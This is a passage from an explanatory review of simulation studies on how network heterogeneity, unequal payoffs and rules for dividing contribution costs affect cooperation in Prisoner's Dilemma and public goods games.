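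These are the payoffs of the two-player public goods game with r = 1.5. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos simulated this game in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (2009), with 1,000 players, a fixed cost per game and r between 1 and 2. Defectors won over the whole range on regular networks, but cooperators were able to dominate on scale-free networks.

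Pacheco and colleagues also calculated that a cooperating hub with k neighbours earns more than a defector next to it when the hub has at least k(2 − r)/r more cooperating neighbours than the defector has. With r = 1.5 and k = 100, the hub needs 36 cooperating neighbours to out-earn any defector with two neighbours, and 84 to out-earn a defecting hub that has 50 cooperating neighbours. Cooperation therefore tends to spread from a hub to its less connected neighbours before it reaches other hubs. Cooperation also needs a sparse network. At r = 1.8, cooperators could hardly survive once players had more than about ten neighbours on average.

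The outcome depends on whether cooperators occupy enough hubs early on. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, used 20 million simulation runs for each type of network to measure whether the number of cooperators tends to rise or fall from each level. On regular networks, the population drifted towards a stable mixture. Scale-free networks had a tipping point that moved during a run as cooperators formed clusters. With T = 1.25, which corresponds to r = 1.67, one of two runs that started with 50% cooperators ended with everyone cooperating and the other with everyone defecting.

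Pinheiro and colleagues found that a two-player game played on a network can have both a tipping point and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. In a well-mixed population, a game needs more than two players to have both.

Starting with 50% cooperators favors cooperation. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) instead started with defectors only and let cooperators appear through rare random changes of strategy. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators still invaded shuffled scale-free networks, unless the temptation was too high for them to take over the hubs. In donation games, where S = 1 − T as in the public goods game, cooperation survived only at low temptations, around T = 1.1. That corresponds to r = 1.83, close to the point where the dilemma disappears. Much of the hub effect's strength in the early studies thus comes from assuming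 that cooperators lose nothing when they meet defectors.

### Unequal payoffs without hubs

A hub earns more than other players and also has more neighbours who can copy it. In *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Perc and Szolnoki (2007) removed the second difference by giving every player four neighbours. They put 90,000 players on a 300 by 300 square lattice, where each plays the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours and follows the Fermi rule with K = 0.1.

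Before each run, every player receives a random number ξ, which represents wealth or social status and never changes. These numbers average zero across the population. When two players meet, the game multiplies all payoffs by 1 + ξ, using the lower of their two values of ξ. This raises or lowers the stakes for both players but keeps the payoffs in the same order, so the dilemma is unchanged. Perc and Szolnoki use the lower value because, they reason, a poorer player cannot match a richer one's stakes.

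They drew ξ from a uniform, an exponential or a power-law distribution. At the greatest spread they allowed, 1 + ξ is never negative and averages 1, and their formulas imply the following differences between players:

| Distribution | Players with a below-average factor | Players with more than ten times the average | Temptation at which cooperators die out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone equal | none | none | 1.01 |
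| Uniform | 50% | none | 1.20 |
| Exponential | 63% | about 4 | 1.28 |
| Power law | 75% | about 740 | 1.34 |

Cooperators survived at higher temptations to defect as inequality increased, although the uniform distribution already produced more than half of the total gain. Inequality also created a broad range of conditions in which defectors died out, which never happened when all players were equal.

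Perc and Szolnoki chose numbers that average zero so that inequality would not change the population's total payoff. But using the lower of the two players' numbers in each game does change it. The average stake falls to two thirds of its original value with the uniform distribution, half with the exponential and a third with the power law. The lower stakes do not seem to drive the result, because they report virtually the same outcome when the higher number applies, which raises the average stake.

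The proposed explanation for the gain is the same feedback as on scale-free networks. Low-ranking players earn little, so they tend to copy a high-ranking neighbour. Followers who copy a cooperator raise its payoff, while those who copy a defector stop contributing to its payoff, which leaves its strategy vulnerable to replacement.

This only works if a high-ranking defector depends on its followers. High-ranking cooperators next to it can resist copying it and continue to support it. Perc and Szolnoki therefore predicted that inequality would help less if high-ranking players were close together. To test this, they used the uniform distribution but gave nearby players similar values, with a correlation that falls off exponentially over a length λ. The correlation between neighbours is about 0.37 with λ = 1 and about 0.87 with λ = 7. As λ increased, the temptation at which cooperators died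 out fell almost linearly, and for large λ it was only slightly higher than among equals.

The result fits their prediction, but it also has a simpler interpretation. When neighbours have similar numbers, hardly anyone is much richer than the people around them, even though the whole population is just as unequal. The test shows that inequality has to exist between neighbours, but doesn't separately show that contact between high-ranking players is harmful.

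Links between hubs help cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks, which also appears to conflict with the lattice result. But a hub with 100 neighbours can link to a few other hubs while nearly all its neighbours are followers, whereas on the lattice with a large λ, nearly all of a high-ranking player's neighbours are also high-ranking.

### Participation costs and averaged payoffs

Hubs do well because they play often and each game adds to their payoff. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, objects that contacts take effort to maintain, so playing often may not be an advantage. Masuda subtracts a participation cost h from both players' payoffs in every game, whether they cooperate or defect. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, everyone loses the same total and the outcome doesn't change, but on a scale-free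 network hubs lose far more than other players.

The simulations compared 5,000 players on a Barabási–Albert network, with eight neighbours on average, to a random network where everyone had exactly eight. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma the results were:

| Cost per game (h) | Where the scale-free network had more cooperation |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.24 | Over a wide range of T, as without the cost |
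| 0.3 | T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

When h = 1, mutual cooperation yields a payoff of exactly zero, so a cooperating hub cannot earn a positive payoff however many cooperators surround it. At about h = 2 and above, players with few neighbours do best only because they lose less. They rarely change strategy, and after 5,000 generations about half the population still cooperated at every level of temptation to defect. Masuda attributes this to the slow pace of change and expects cooperation to decline eventually.

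Masuda calls the cost that removes the advantage relatively small, but at 0.24 it is about a quarter of what a player gains from mutual cooperation. The advantage disappears at every temptation only when the cost cancels the whole gain. The hub mechanism therefore still works where a typical encounter leaves players clearly better off. The objection does show that, on networks with hubs, the result depends on what a payoff of zero means. This doesn't matter in well-mixed populations or on regular networks, where adding a constant to every payoff has no effect.

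Dividing each player's total payoff by their number of neighbours also removes the advantage of playing often. Whether to use the total or the average depends on what payoffs represent. If they are food or offspring, the total matters, but someone who wants to know how well a strategy works might look at the average per game.

In the same study that followed the last defecting hub, Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from totals to averages. A player with total payoff P and k neighbours had a success of

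αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where α = 1 means totals and α = 0 means averages. With totals, cooperators dominated the scale-free network at every temptation between 1 and 2. With averages, they practically disappeared above T = 1.2, much as they do on regular networks.

Between these extremes cooperation declined gradually, and the hubs were the last to stop cooperating. At T = 1.5 they remained mostly cooperators until α was almost zero, although defection had already spread among players with few neighbours. Suppose a cooperating hub has 100 neighbours, 90 of them cooperators, and one of the defectors has two neighbours who both cooperate. With fully averaged payoffs the defector earns 1.5 and the hub 0.9, but the hub earns more once α exceeds about 0.007. The hub mechanism therefore weakens under partial averaging and disappears only when averaging is complete. Szolnoki and colleagues found that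 when α was close to zero, cooperating hubs lost their positions too often to keep their neighbours cooperating.

Ichinose and Sayama found that the choice between total and average payoffs matters less in denser networks, at least when cooperators start out rare. As the average number of neighbours rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell with total payoffs and rose with average payoffs, narrowing the gap.

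Heterogeneity can help cooperation even when payoffs are fully averaged. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2008), in *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, used averaged payoffs throughout but made some players less likely to be copied, whatever they earned. On a scale-free network without this restriction, cooperators died out above T = 1.09. When the restriction applied to a random half of the players, cooperators survived up to T = 1.26. When a player's chance of being copied was proportional to their number of neighbours, cooperators survived over the whole range up to T = 2.

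So the mechanism needs players who are copied much more often than they copy others. A large income can give players this influence, but it is not essential. Averaging removes this source of influence but leaves any others in place.

### Clustered cooperators and hubs

In all these models, cooperation spreads from a few influential players. On a lattice, network reciprocity relies instead on compact groups of cooperators that meet defectors only at their borders. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, asked whether such groups can also form in scale-free networks with many triangles of connected players, which are common in reality. Kleineberg also notes that experiments with people have not confirmed that heterogeneous networks help cooperation.

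In Kleineberg's model every player has a position on a circle, and players who are close together are more likely to be neighbours. Hubs also have many links to distant parts of the circle. The networks had 20,000 players with an average of six neighbours each, and Kleineberg could vary the clustering and the inequality of degrees. Degrees follow a power law with exponent −γ, so a lower γ means larger hubs.

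The main simulations used T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the payoffs of the two-player public goods game with r = 1.5. Half the players started as cooperators, placed in one of three ways:

| Starting position of cooperators | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Random | Very little cooperation on any of the networks |
| Mostly on hubs | High cooperation if γ is low enough; otherwise defectors take over |
| Together on one half of the circle | Cooperators survive if γ is above about 2.5 and clustering is above about 0.5 |

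A compact group also had to contain more than about 1,000 players. Large hubs harm such groups because the hubs' long-distance links connect cooperators to defectors far beyond the border. In a small example where a quarter of the players cooperated, a compact group had 53 links to defectors, while a connected group of the same size spread around the circle had 125. Heterogeneity can therefore hinder cooperation if cooperators rely on staying together.

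Kleineberg found the same contrast in two real networks. On a map of the Internet with very large hubs (γ = 2.1), cooperation survived under harsher conditions when cooperators started on the hubs. In a network of 1,905 scientists linked by joint papers (γ = 3.9), it survived under harsher conditions when they started as a compact group.

This limits the hub mechanism but does not refute it. On sufficiently unequal networks, cooperating hubs could bring most of the population to cooperate. Compact groups mainly preserved existing cooperation, and the final share of cooperators levelled off near the initial 50% even in the largest networks. The protection that compact groups provide does not depend entirely on a favourable starting position, though. In a milder dilemma (T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, or r = 1.71), cooperators were placed at random on a network with γ = 2.8. Their numbers fell at first,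 but the survivors were concentrated in a few parts of the circle, and cooperation spread again from there.

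## What unequal shares of the good do in group games

Perc extended the question from pairs to groups, giving some players larger shares of the public good than others. He ran the game on the square lattice, the triangular lattice and a random regular graph, which links each player to four others at random. Everyone on a given network has the same number of neighbours, so players differ only in their shares.

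Before each run, every player receives a random number h, which never changes and averages zero across the population. In a group with n cooperators the payoffs are:

- cooperator: (1 + h)rn/G − 1
- defector: (1 + h)rn/G

Each player's share of every pool is multiplied by a factor 1 + h, so a player with a factor of 2 gets twice the normal share. All contributors put in the same amount. An amplitude η controls how widely the factors vary. They lie between 1 − η and 1 + η when drawn from a uniform distribution, and start at 1 − η with no upper limit when drawn from an exponential one.

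On the square lattice, uniformly distributed shares made it much easier for cooperators to survive. The survival threshold was r = 3.74 at η = 0.1, the same as with equal shares, but it fell to 2.45 at η = 1 and 0.45 at η = 10. Defectors died out only at intermediate amplitudes.

Exponential shares produced almost the same survival threshold as uniform ones. But where the two strategies coexisted, there were substantially fewer cooperators than with uniform shares, and the range in which everyone cooperated was much smaller. The pattern was the same on the triangular lattice. On the random graph, no range existed with exponential shares in which everyone cooperated. Perc concludes that moderate inequality supports cooperation in groups better than strong inequality.

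### Who gains from contributing

A contributor gets back (1 + h)r/G from each unit, so contributing pays for itself if the player's factor exceeds G/r. With η = 1 and groups of five, the two distributions give these proportions:

| r | Factor needed | Players who gain by contributing, uniform shares | Same, exponential shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.50 | none | 8% |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | none | 13.5% |
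| 3 | 1.67 | 17% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 38% | 29% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 50% | 37% |

At r = 2.5, more than an eighth of players with exponential shares face no dilemma. But the median factor is 0.69, so half the players get back less than 0.35 for each unit they contribute, compared with 0.5 when shares are equal.

Exponential shares gain no advantage at low r from the favoured eighth, who don't start cooperating because players in this model imitate their neighbours. With r = 2.5, a player with a factor of 3 and two cooperators among the other members of each of their five groups earns 15 by defecting and 17.5 by cooperating. A cooperating neighbour with the median factor and equally cooperative groups earns about 0.2. If the favoured player defects, they therefore have practically no chance of copying this neighbour, even though cooperating would earn them 2.5 more. Whether they cooperate depends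 on the strategy they started with.

The outcome would be different if players considered their own prospects. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) analyses such a rule for a single group whose members differ in how much they contribute and in their multiplication factors. The net cost of contributing then depends only on a player's own contribution and factor, whatever the others do. The same is true of Perc's shares. If players followed this rule without errors, the table would simply give the proportion of cooperators, and exponential shares would produce more cooperation than uniform ones below r ≈ 3.1 and less above it. The ranking of the two distributions thus depends on the update rule as well as on the inequality. (Real people may follow neither rule. In an experiment by Kolle (2015), giving group members unequal valuations of the good lowered voluntary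 contributions.)

### Why cooperators can survive with r below 1

When r is below 1, the group loses on every contribution and would be better off if cooperation died out, so a survival threshold of 0.45 does not mean that cooperation benefits the group.

Cooperators can survive anyway because the shares do not have to add up to the pool. The model multiplies each player's normal share by their factor without taking anything from the other members, so members of a group with an average factor of 1.3 receive 1.3 times the pool in total. In a group of five, a player whose factor is above 5 receives more than the entire pool. Perc describes this as effectively collecting shares from players outside the group. He says it begins at about η = G, which is also roughly where the survival threshold falls below 1.

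The lowest factors become negative once η exceeds 1. With uniformly distributed shares and η = 10, factors range from −9 to 11, and 45% of players lose something whenever a member of their group contributes.

Perc writes that the game is essentially overridden at such amplitudes. Cooperators and defectors are about equally common wherever they coexist, regardless of r. This is probably because the most favoured players earn more than their neighbours whatever they do, so they keep their initial strategies and their neighbours copy them. Since half of all players start as cooperators, about half of these favoured players do too. With exponential shares, this state begins at about η = 0.7, before any factor becomes negative.

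The two low thresholds are also close to the r at which a player with the largest possible share breaks even. With uniform shares, this r is G/(1 + η), which is 2.5 at η = 1 and 0.4545 at η = 10. The simulations gave 2.45 and 0.45. At high amplitudes, the threshold may therefore depend mainly on the players with the largest shares. This cannot be the whole explanation, because exponential shares have no upper limit but give nearly the same threshold.

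### How far the comparison with pairs holds

Perc contrasts his result with the earlier study by Perc and Szolnoki, in which cooperators in pairs survived higher temptations the more unequal the distribution was. The two studies differ in more than the number of players per game:

| | Pairs (2008) | Groups (2011) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the factor multiplies | The whole payoff | The share of the good, but not the cost |
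| Whose factor applies | The lower of the two players' factors, for both | Each player's own |
| Amplitude | At most 1 | Up to 10 in the reported thresholds |
| How the distributions rank | By the temptation at which cooperators die out | By how many players cooperate and how often everyone does |

Inequality left the dilemma intact in the pairwise study, but in the group study it removed the dilemma for some players and made it worse for others. A closer comparison would use either a group game in which the factor multiplied the whole payoff, including the cost, or a pairwise game with unequal shares, but Perc ran neither.

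If we rank the distributions in both studies by when cooperators die out, strong inequality beats moderate inequality in pairs and ties with it in groups. This difference between pairs and groups is smaller than the one in the headline result. The finding that strong inequality does worse in groups rests on the other two measures, which the pairwise study did not use to rank its distributions.

The size of the all-cooperator range is also difficult to measure. When differences between players are permanent, the losing strategy can survive for a very long time in patches where local conditions favor it. Perc warns that a slow extinction may then look like stable coexistence even in very long simulations, especially near the point where defectors should disappear. He suggests redrawing the factors very slowly during a run to speed up extinction. This would be a useful way to check whether the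 all-cooperator range is really missing on the random graph.

At the same η, exponential shares are more spread out than uniform ones. The standard deviation of the factors is η with exponential shares and 0.58η with uniform ones, so exponential shares at η = 0.58 are as spread out as uniform shares at η = 1, although they are more skewed. Perc does not measure inequality by standard deviation. But since uniform shares also stop helping when η is large, some of the disadvantage of exponential shares could come from their greater spread rather than from a few players being far above the rest.

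### Shared groups as an explanation

Perc attributes the difference between pairs and groups to the indirect links between players who share a group but are not neighbours. As evidence, he cites the similar results from the three networks, which differ in clustering and spatial layout. These results fit his explanation but do not isolate the effect of the indirect links, because no simulation removed only those links.

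Such links could plausibly protect favoured defectors. In pairwise games on a network, defecting leaders eventually fall because a defector earns nothing once all its neighbours copy it. In the group game on the square lattice, 12 of a player's 20 encounters are with players who are not neighbours. If everyone in reach cooperates at first and the four neighbours then become defectors, the leader keeps 60% of its income. With a factor of 4, it still earns more than twice what an average player in the same place would have earned before anyone switched. Strong inequality creates more leaders like this, which would explain why defectors persist.

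The corresponding figure is also 60% on the random graph, but it is 43% on the triangular lattice, where neighbours share four groups instead of two. So this count cannot explain why only the random graph lost its all-cooperator range completely. The explanation also does not require games that cannot be reduced to pairs, since the game stays linear when shares are unequal.

*Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation* (Guan, Wu and Wang, 2007) comes closer to testing what happens without indirect links. It simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice, where each player's payoff came only from the group centred on them. Only the four neighbours can affect that player's payoff, so the game amounts to a set of donation games between neighbours. With equal players and r = 4.8, cooperation peaked at an intermediate level of noise, as it does in pairwise games on this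 lattice but not in the full group game. This supports the idea that indirect links change how group games respond to noise, although it doesn't directly test the effect of unequal shares.

The study mainly examined unequal teaching activity, meaning that some players are copied less often than others with the same payoff. A fraction of the players were fully active. For the rest, Guan and colleagues multiplied the probability that a neighbour would copy them by a number between 0 and 1. At r = 4.8, cooperation was highest when about 33% of players were fully active, or 40% if everyone updated at the same time. The researchers note that this resembles earlier results for the Prisoner's Dilemma, as expected given how they calculated payoffs.

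The peak at an intermediate fraction of fully active players does not support moderate inequality either. If nobody or everybody is fully active, all players are alike, so any benefit from their differences has to peak somewhere in between. The strength of the inequality depends on how rarely others copy the less active players. Stronger inequality led to more cooperation, which was highest at a multiplier of 0.01, the lowest value tested.

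### When inequality has no effect

All these benefits depend on payoffs strongly influencing who copies whom. In *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) studied pairwise games in which payoffs depend on a player's position in a large network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. Under weak selection, the population evolves approximately as if everyone had the average payoffs, for four common update rules. In a donation game with unequal costs and benefits, the rule b/c > k for death-birth updating therefore applies to the average benefit and the average cost, regardless of how large the inequality is or where the rich players are.

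Perc's factors average 1, so by this reasoning they should have no effect when selection is weak. The theorem only covers games between neighbours, but the same reasoning applies to groups on a lattice. If payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, each player's factor adds a small effect. All positions on a lattice are equivalent, so the effects of factors above and below 1 cancel. Inequality helps cooperation in the simulations only because favoured players earn so much more than their neighbours that they almost never copy those neighbours.

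This cancellation requires inequality to be random. *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations* (2025) considers cooperators who each give preferentially to a chosen neighbour. It presents an algorithm that picks these recipients to minimise the benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperation emerges. Unequal sharing can then affect cooperation because it depends on the network positions of the giver and the recipient.

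### Unequal groups and larger shares for hubs

Shi, Zhuang and Wang (2010) varied the productivity of groups instead of the shares within them. In *Group diversity promotes cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, they drew the multiplication factor r from a uniform, an exponential or a power-law distribution. All three promoted cooperation. For most parameter values, cooperation was highest with the uniform distribution and lowest with the power law. This ranking agrees with Perc's and reverses the one in the pairwise study.

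The agreement is informative because the inequality is of a different kind. A productive group benefits all its members equally, and a player on the square lattice averages over five groups. If r has an exponential distribution starting at zero, with a mean of 2.5, a player gains by contributing to all five groups only when their average r exceeds 5. This is true of about 3% of players, compared with 13.5% when the shares are exponential. Extreme advantages are thus much rarer, yet the uniform distribution still did better.

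Shi and colleagues also found that exponential and power-law factors had an optimal amplitude, beyond which more inequality reduced cooperation. The strong inequality of the power law led to less cooperation, but that cooperation was the least sensitive to noise.

On scale-free networks, an obvious way to create unequal shares is to base them on players' numbers of neighbours. In *Promotion of cooperation induced by nonuniform payoff allocation in spatial public goods game* (2010), a player with k neighbours has a weight of k to the power α and receives payoffs in proportion to that weight. Consider a group of three whose members have 2, 4 and 100 neighbours:

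| α | Share of the player with 2 neighbours | With 4 | With 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 15% | 75% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 94% |

The simulations showed that cooperation peaked at a particular value of α. In *Evolutionary public goods games on scale-free networks with unequal payoff allocation mechanism*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2010) found such a peak only when r was large. When r was small, both positive and negative values of α promoted cooperation, so it helped to favour either the hubs or the many players with few neighbours.

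The shares in the table, unlike Perc's, add up to the whole pool, so one member's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Members gain by contributing only if their share exceeds 1/r, and however unequal the shares, fewer than r members can meet that condition. With r = 2, the hub in the example already gains by contributing at α = 0.5. Raising α to 1 gives no one else an incentive to contribute, and cuts the combined share of the other two members from 25% to 6%. This may partly explain the optimum, although players who imitate do not respond to incentives directly.

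*The effect of asymmetric payoff mechanism on evolutionary networked prisoner's dilemma game* (2009) reports that favouring hubs strongly promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma on scale-free networks. The effect vanished under a learning rule that removed the differences between players. This fits the other pairwise studies, in which larger payoffs helped cooperation by making hubs more influential.

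### Shares that grow with success

In the models so far, a player's share does not depend on how well they have done. In another version, more successful players receive larger shares, which is known as the Matthew effect after the Bible verse in which those who have are given more. Perc introduced it to the public goods game in *Success-driven distribution of public goods promotes cooperation but preserves defection* (2011), where it promoted cooperation but did not eliminate defectors.

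Wang (2023), in *The role of intra- and inter-group Matthew effect in the social dilemma*, examined this more closely with 10,000 players on a square lattice. The shares again add up to the whole pool, and each member's share is proportional to exp(wP), where P is their payoff in the previous round and w is the strength of the Matthew effect. A member who earned 1 unit more than another gets a share 1.2 times as large in the next round with w = 0.2, 2.7 times with w = 1 and about 22,000 times with w = 10.

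When P was a player's average payoff from all their groups, the result depended on r:

- Below about r = 4, cooperators appeared once w reached about 1, under conditions where they would otherwise have died out.
- Above about r = 4, the effect reduced cooperation, and a moderate w reduced it most. Between about 4 and 6, a moderate w eliminated cooperators entirely, while a very strong effect let some of them return.

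So moderate inequality is not always best in groups. Perc's favoured players are equally likely to start as cooperators or defectors. Here, however, defectors earn more than cooperators with the same share in the same group, and their larger payoffs then bring them larger shares. The parameter w also measures how strongly shares respond to success, so a moderate w need not produce a moderately unequal population.

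Wang then made P specific to each group, so that success in one group brought a larger share only there. This did not help cooperators at low r, but at high r more of them survived than when success carried over between groups. Wang attributes this to players at the border between clusters of cooperators and defectors. A defector there does well in the groups with many cooperators, and so gets larger shares in those groups in the next round. If the player has since switched to cooperation, the larger shares make the switch look successful, and the remaining defectors are more likely to follow. Combining the two versions led to less cooperation than either one alone.

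*Evolution of cooperation under a biased allocation mechanism* (2025) divides players by a group attribute and gives them unequal payoffs depending on which attribute is in the majority. On random networks, a moderate bias again promoted cooperation most, especially when r was also moderate.

Some forms of strong inequality can still help cooperation in groups. Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2017), in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods game*, kept the shares equal but let cooperators put more of a fixed budget into the groups that had given them the highest payoffs. The more strongly players favoured profitable groups, the lower the r at which cooperation spread, even when nearly everyone put most of their budget into a single group. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) reports that unequal contributions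 can also harm cooperation.

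## Why it matters how contributors divide their costs

A cooperator who belongs to many groups contributes to many pools, so a model has to specify whether well-connected cooperators contribute more in total than others. In 2008, Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco tested both options on scale-free networks and found far more cooperation with one of them.

In their model every player forms a group with all their neighbours, as on the lattice, so a player with k neighbours plays k + 1 games. Cooperators follow one of two rules:

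- Fixed cost per game: a cooperator pays 1 unit into every group, or k + 1 units in total.
- Fixed cost per individual: a cooperator pays 1 unit in total, divided equally, so each group gets 1/(k + 1).

Under a fixed cost per game, a cooperator with 100 neighbours contributes 101 units in total. Under a fixed cost per individual, that player puts about a hundredth of a unit into each group, while a cooperator with two neighbours puts in a third of a unit. Battiston and colleagues consider the fixed cost per individual suitable for a finite resource that players divide equally, such as time. In the lecture slides *evolutionary dynamics of collective action*, Pacheco (2009) expects real situations to fall between the two rules.

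The simulations had 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours each, and ran for a million generations. Half the players started as cooperators. Players imitated neighbours with higher total payoffs, as in the pairwise studies.

With a fixed cost per individual, cooperation became viable on scale-free networks when r divided by the average group size was about 0.3 (r = 1.5). Perc and colleagues report that this is less than half the value for lattices, and that defectors disappeared from scale-free networks at values of r well below those cooperators needed to survive on regular networks. With a fixed cost per game, scale-free networks helped cooperation much less.

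The figure of 0.3 is an average over very different groups. About half the players in such a network have two neighbours, so the groups centred on them have three members, and r/G is 0.5 when r = 1.5. In a group centred on a hub with 100 neighbours, it is 0.015. Some of the advantage over the lattice could therefore come from the many small groups. But the groups are the same under both cost rules, so group size cannot be why one rule works so much better. On a regular network, switching rules divides everyone's payoffs by the same number, which only weakens selection, so the difference between the rules has to come from unequal contributions.

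### What cooperation costs a hub

In one example, a hub has four neighbours, all cooperators with no other links. The hub belongs to its own group of five and to four groups of two, and r is 1.5.

Under a fixed cost per game, a defecting hub gets 1.5 × 4/5 = 1.2 from its own group and 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 from each of the other four, or 4.2 in total. If it cooperates, every group is fully cooperative and the hub gets 1.5 from each, or 7.5 in total. Subtracting the 5 units it contributed leaves 2.5.

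Under a fixed cost per individual, the neighbours put half a unit into each of their two groups, so a defecting hub gets 2.1, half as much as before. A cooperating hub contributes 1 in total, 0.2 to each pool, and receives 2.76, which leaves it with 1.76.

| | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hub's payoff if it defects | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Hub's payoff if it cooperates | 2.5 | 1.76 |
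| Loss from cooperating | 1.7 (40%) | 0.34 (16%) |

The gap widens as the hub gains neighbours. With 100 such neighbours, cooperating costs the hub 26.0 out of 76.5 under a fixed cost per game. Under a fixed cost per individual, it costs the hub only 0.26 out of 38.2, because the hub contributes no more in total than any other cooperator but still collects from every neighbour.

When hubs divide a fixed total contribution among their games, a cooperating hub earns almost as much from the start as a defecting hub with equally cooperative neighbours. This removes an obstacle that cooperators face in the pairwise games, where a defecting hub at first earns much more than a cooperating one.

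### How many cooperating neighbours a hub needs

Because players imitate, a hub's cooperation spreads if the hub earns more than its defecting neighbours, whatever it could have earned by defecting itself. Rong, Yang and Wang (2010), in *Feedback reciprocity mechanism promotes the cooperation of highly clustered scale-free networks*, calculated when this happens under a fixed cost per individual. Suppose a cooperating hub has k neighbours, n of whom cooperate, and everyone further away defects. Each neighbour's own group has G members, and there are no triangles. The hub earns more than a defecting neighbour if

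(r/G)[(k − 1)/(k + 1) + n/G] > 1.

Repeating the calculation for a fixed cost per game gives

(r/G)[(k − 1)/(k + 1) + n/(k + 1)] > 1.

The only change is in the last term, which measures how much each cooperating neighbour helps. With neighbours' groups of three and a hub with 100 neighbours, each cooperating neighbour counts about 34 times as much under a fixed cost per individual. The number of cooperating neighbours that the hub needs is then:

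| Hub's neighbours | r | Needed, fixed cost per game | Needed, fixed cost per individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | not possible | 4 |
| 100 | 1.5 | not possible | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 53 | 2 |

A hub with no cooperating neighbours gains nothing from the more favourable rule, since the two conditions are identical when n = 0. It needs r to exceed G(k + 1)/(k − 1), which is always above the size of its neighbours' groups. Pacheco treats this as the worst possible position for a cooperator and notes that the required r falls as the hub gains neighbours. So a fixed cost per individual does not let a lone cooperator start the process at low r, but it greatly reduces the number of cooperating neighbours that a cooperating hub needs.

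Rong and colleagues also tried starting with only ten cooperators among 5,000 players. These were the best-connected player and nine of its neighbours with few links, which is the best possible starting position for cooperators. With r = 1.8 and an average of six neighbours per player, cooperators eventually made up more than 60% of the population.

Cooperation spread faster when the network contained more triangles. If two neighbours of a cooperating hub are linked, each belongs to the other's group. The hub belongs to both groups, so it profits from their contributions there too. Rong and colleagues raised the clustering from about 0 to 0.6 without changing how many links each player had, and found that cooperation persisted at lower values of r.

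### The cost rule also matters in pairs

Dividing a fixed cost also helps cooperators in two-player games. Pacheco and colleagues applied both rules to the two-player public goods game, where a cooperator contributes either 1 unit in each game or 1 unit in total. With a fixed total, cooperators did much better on scale-free networks for every r between 1 and 2, and moderately better on networks with less variation in degree.

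A fixed total also made cooperation possible in denser networks. At r = 1.8, cooperators survived up to an average of roughly 40 neighbours, compared with about ten under a fixed cost per game. The tipping point, the share of cooperators above which their number tended to grow, almost disappeared as well. In a scale-free network of 500 players, it was below 0.4% of the population at r = 1.5 and below 0.6% at r = 1.25, so two or three cooperators were typically enough to start this growth, provided they were neighbours.

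Pacheco and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the act of giving can matter more than the amount. Their example is a celebrity who gives to a charity in front of a large audience. The gift may be small compared with the celebrity's wealth and the total raised, but many people copy the decision to give. In the model, a player who copies a cooperating hub copies its decision to contribute, not the amount it gives each group. A follower with two neighbours contributes a third of a unit to each group, about 34 times as much as a hub with 100 neighbours.

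### Links between hubs

The original study used networks in which hubs had no strong tendency to link to one another or to players with few neighbours. Rong and Wu varied this tendency in *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* (2009). Cooperation did worse when well-connected players mostly linked to each other, because the hubs formed a core that could not influence the poorly connected players at the edge of the network, where defection spread easily.

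When hubs mostly linked to players with few neighbours, cooperators persisted at very low r. Rong and Wu attribute this to the hubs' lack of contact with each other, which meant they almost always kept their initial strategies. This isolation should also protect defecting hubs, so it helps cooperators survive but doesn't necessarily help them take over.

Some contact between hubs can nevertheless help, as weak-selection results from Wang and Su show for a fixed cost per game. They calculated thresholds for networks made of stars, each with one hub and a large number of neighbours who have no other links. A player's payoff was the average over their groups. They then linked all the hubs to one another:

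| Number of linked hubs | Lowest r, comparison with one neighbour | Lowest r, death-birth updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.82 |
| Very many | 2 | 1.33 |

If players use total payoffs instead of averages, two linked stars favour cooperation at any r above 1 under death-birth updating. These networks avoid the problem that Rong and Wu found because every hub keeps direct links to its own many peripheral players. Links between hubs are harmful when they replace links to the periphery, but here they are added to those links.

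A large single star has almost no dilemma left at r = 4, although Wang and Su also describe it as particularly good for cooperation because its threshold of 4 stays the same however large the hub's group becomes. A player at the edge contributes one unit to each of two groups and gets back r/2 from their own group of two, plus almost nothing from the hub's group. They therefore gain by contributing once r exceeds about 4, and the hub gains once r exceeds about 2. The thresholds for linked hubs are more impressive, because they are low enough that the players at the edge still lose by contributing.

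Wang and Su found that on scale-free networks of 100 players, stronger inequality in degree first lowered the threshold slightly and then raised it. This is consistent with the weaker effect of a fixed cost per game in the 2008 simulations. Averaging payoffs also weakens the hubs, as it does in pairwise games.

In all these models, each group consists of a player and that player's neighbours. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) instead applies both cost rules to groups of a fixed size, which separates the number of groups a player joins from the size of those groups.

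### Goods that cost more than they yield

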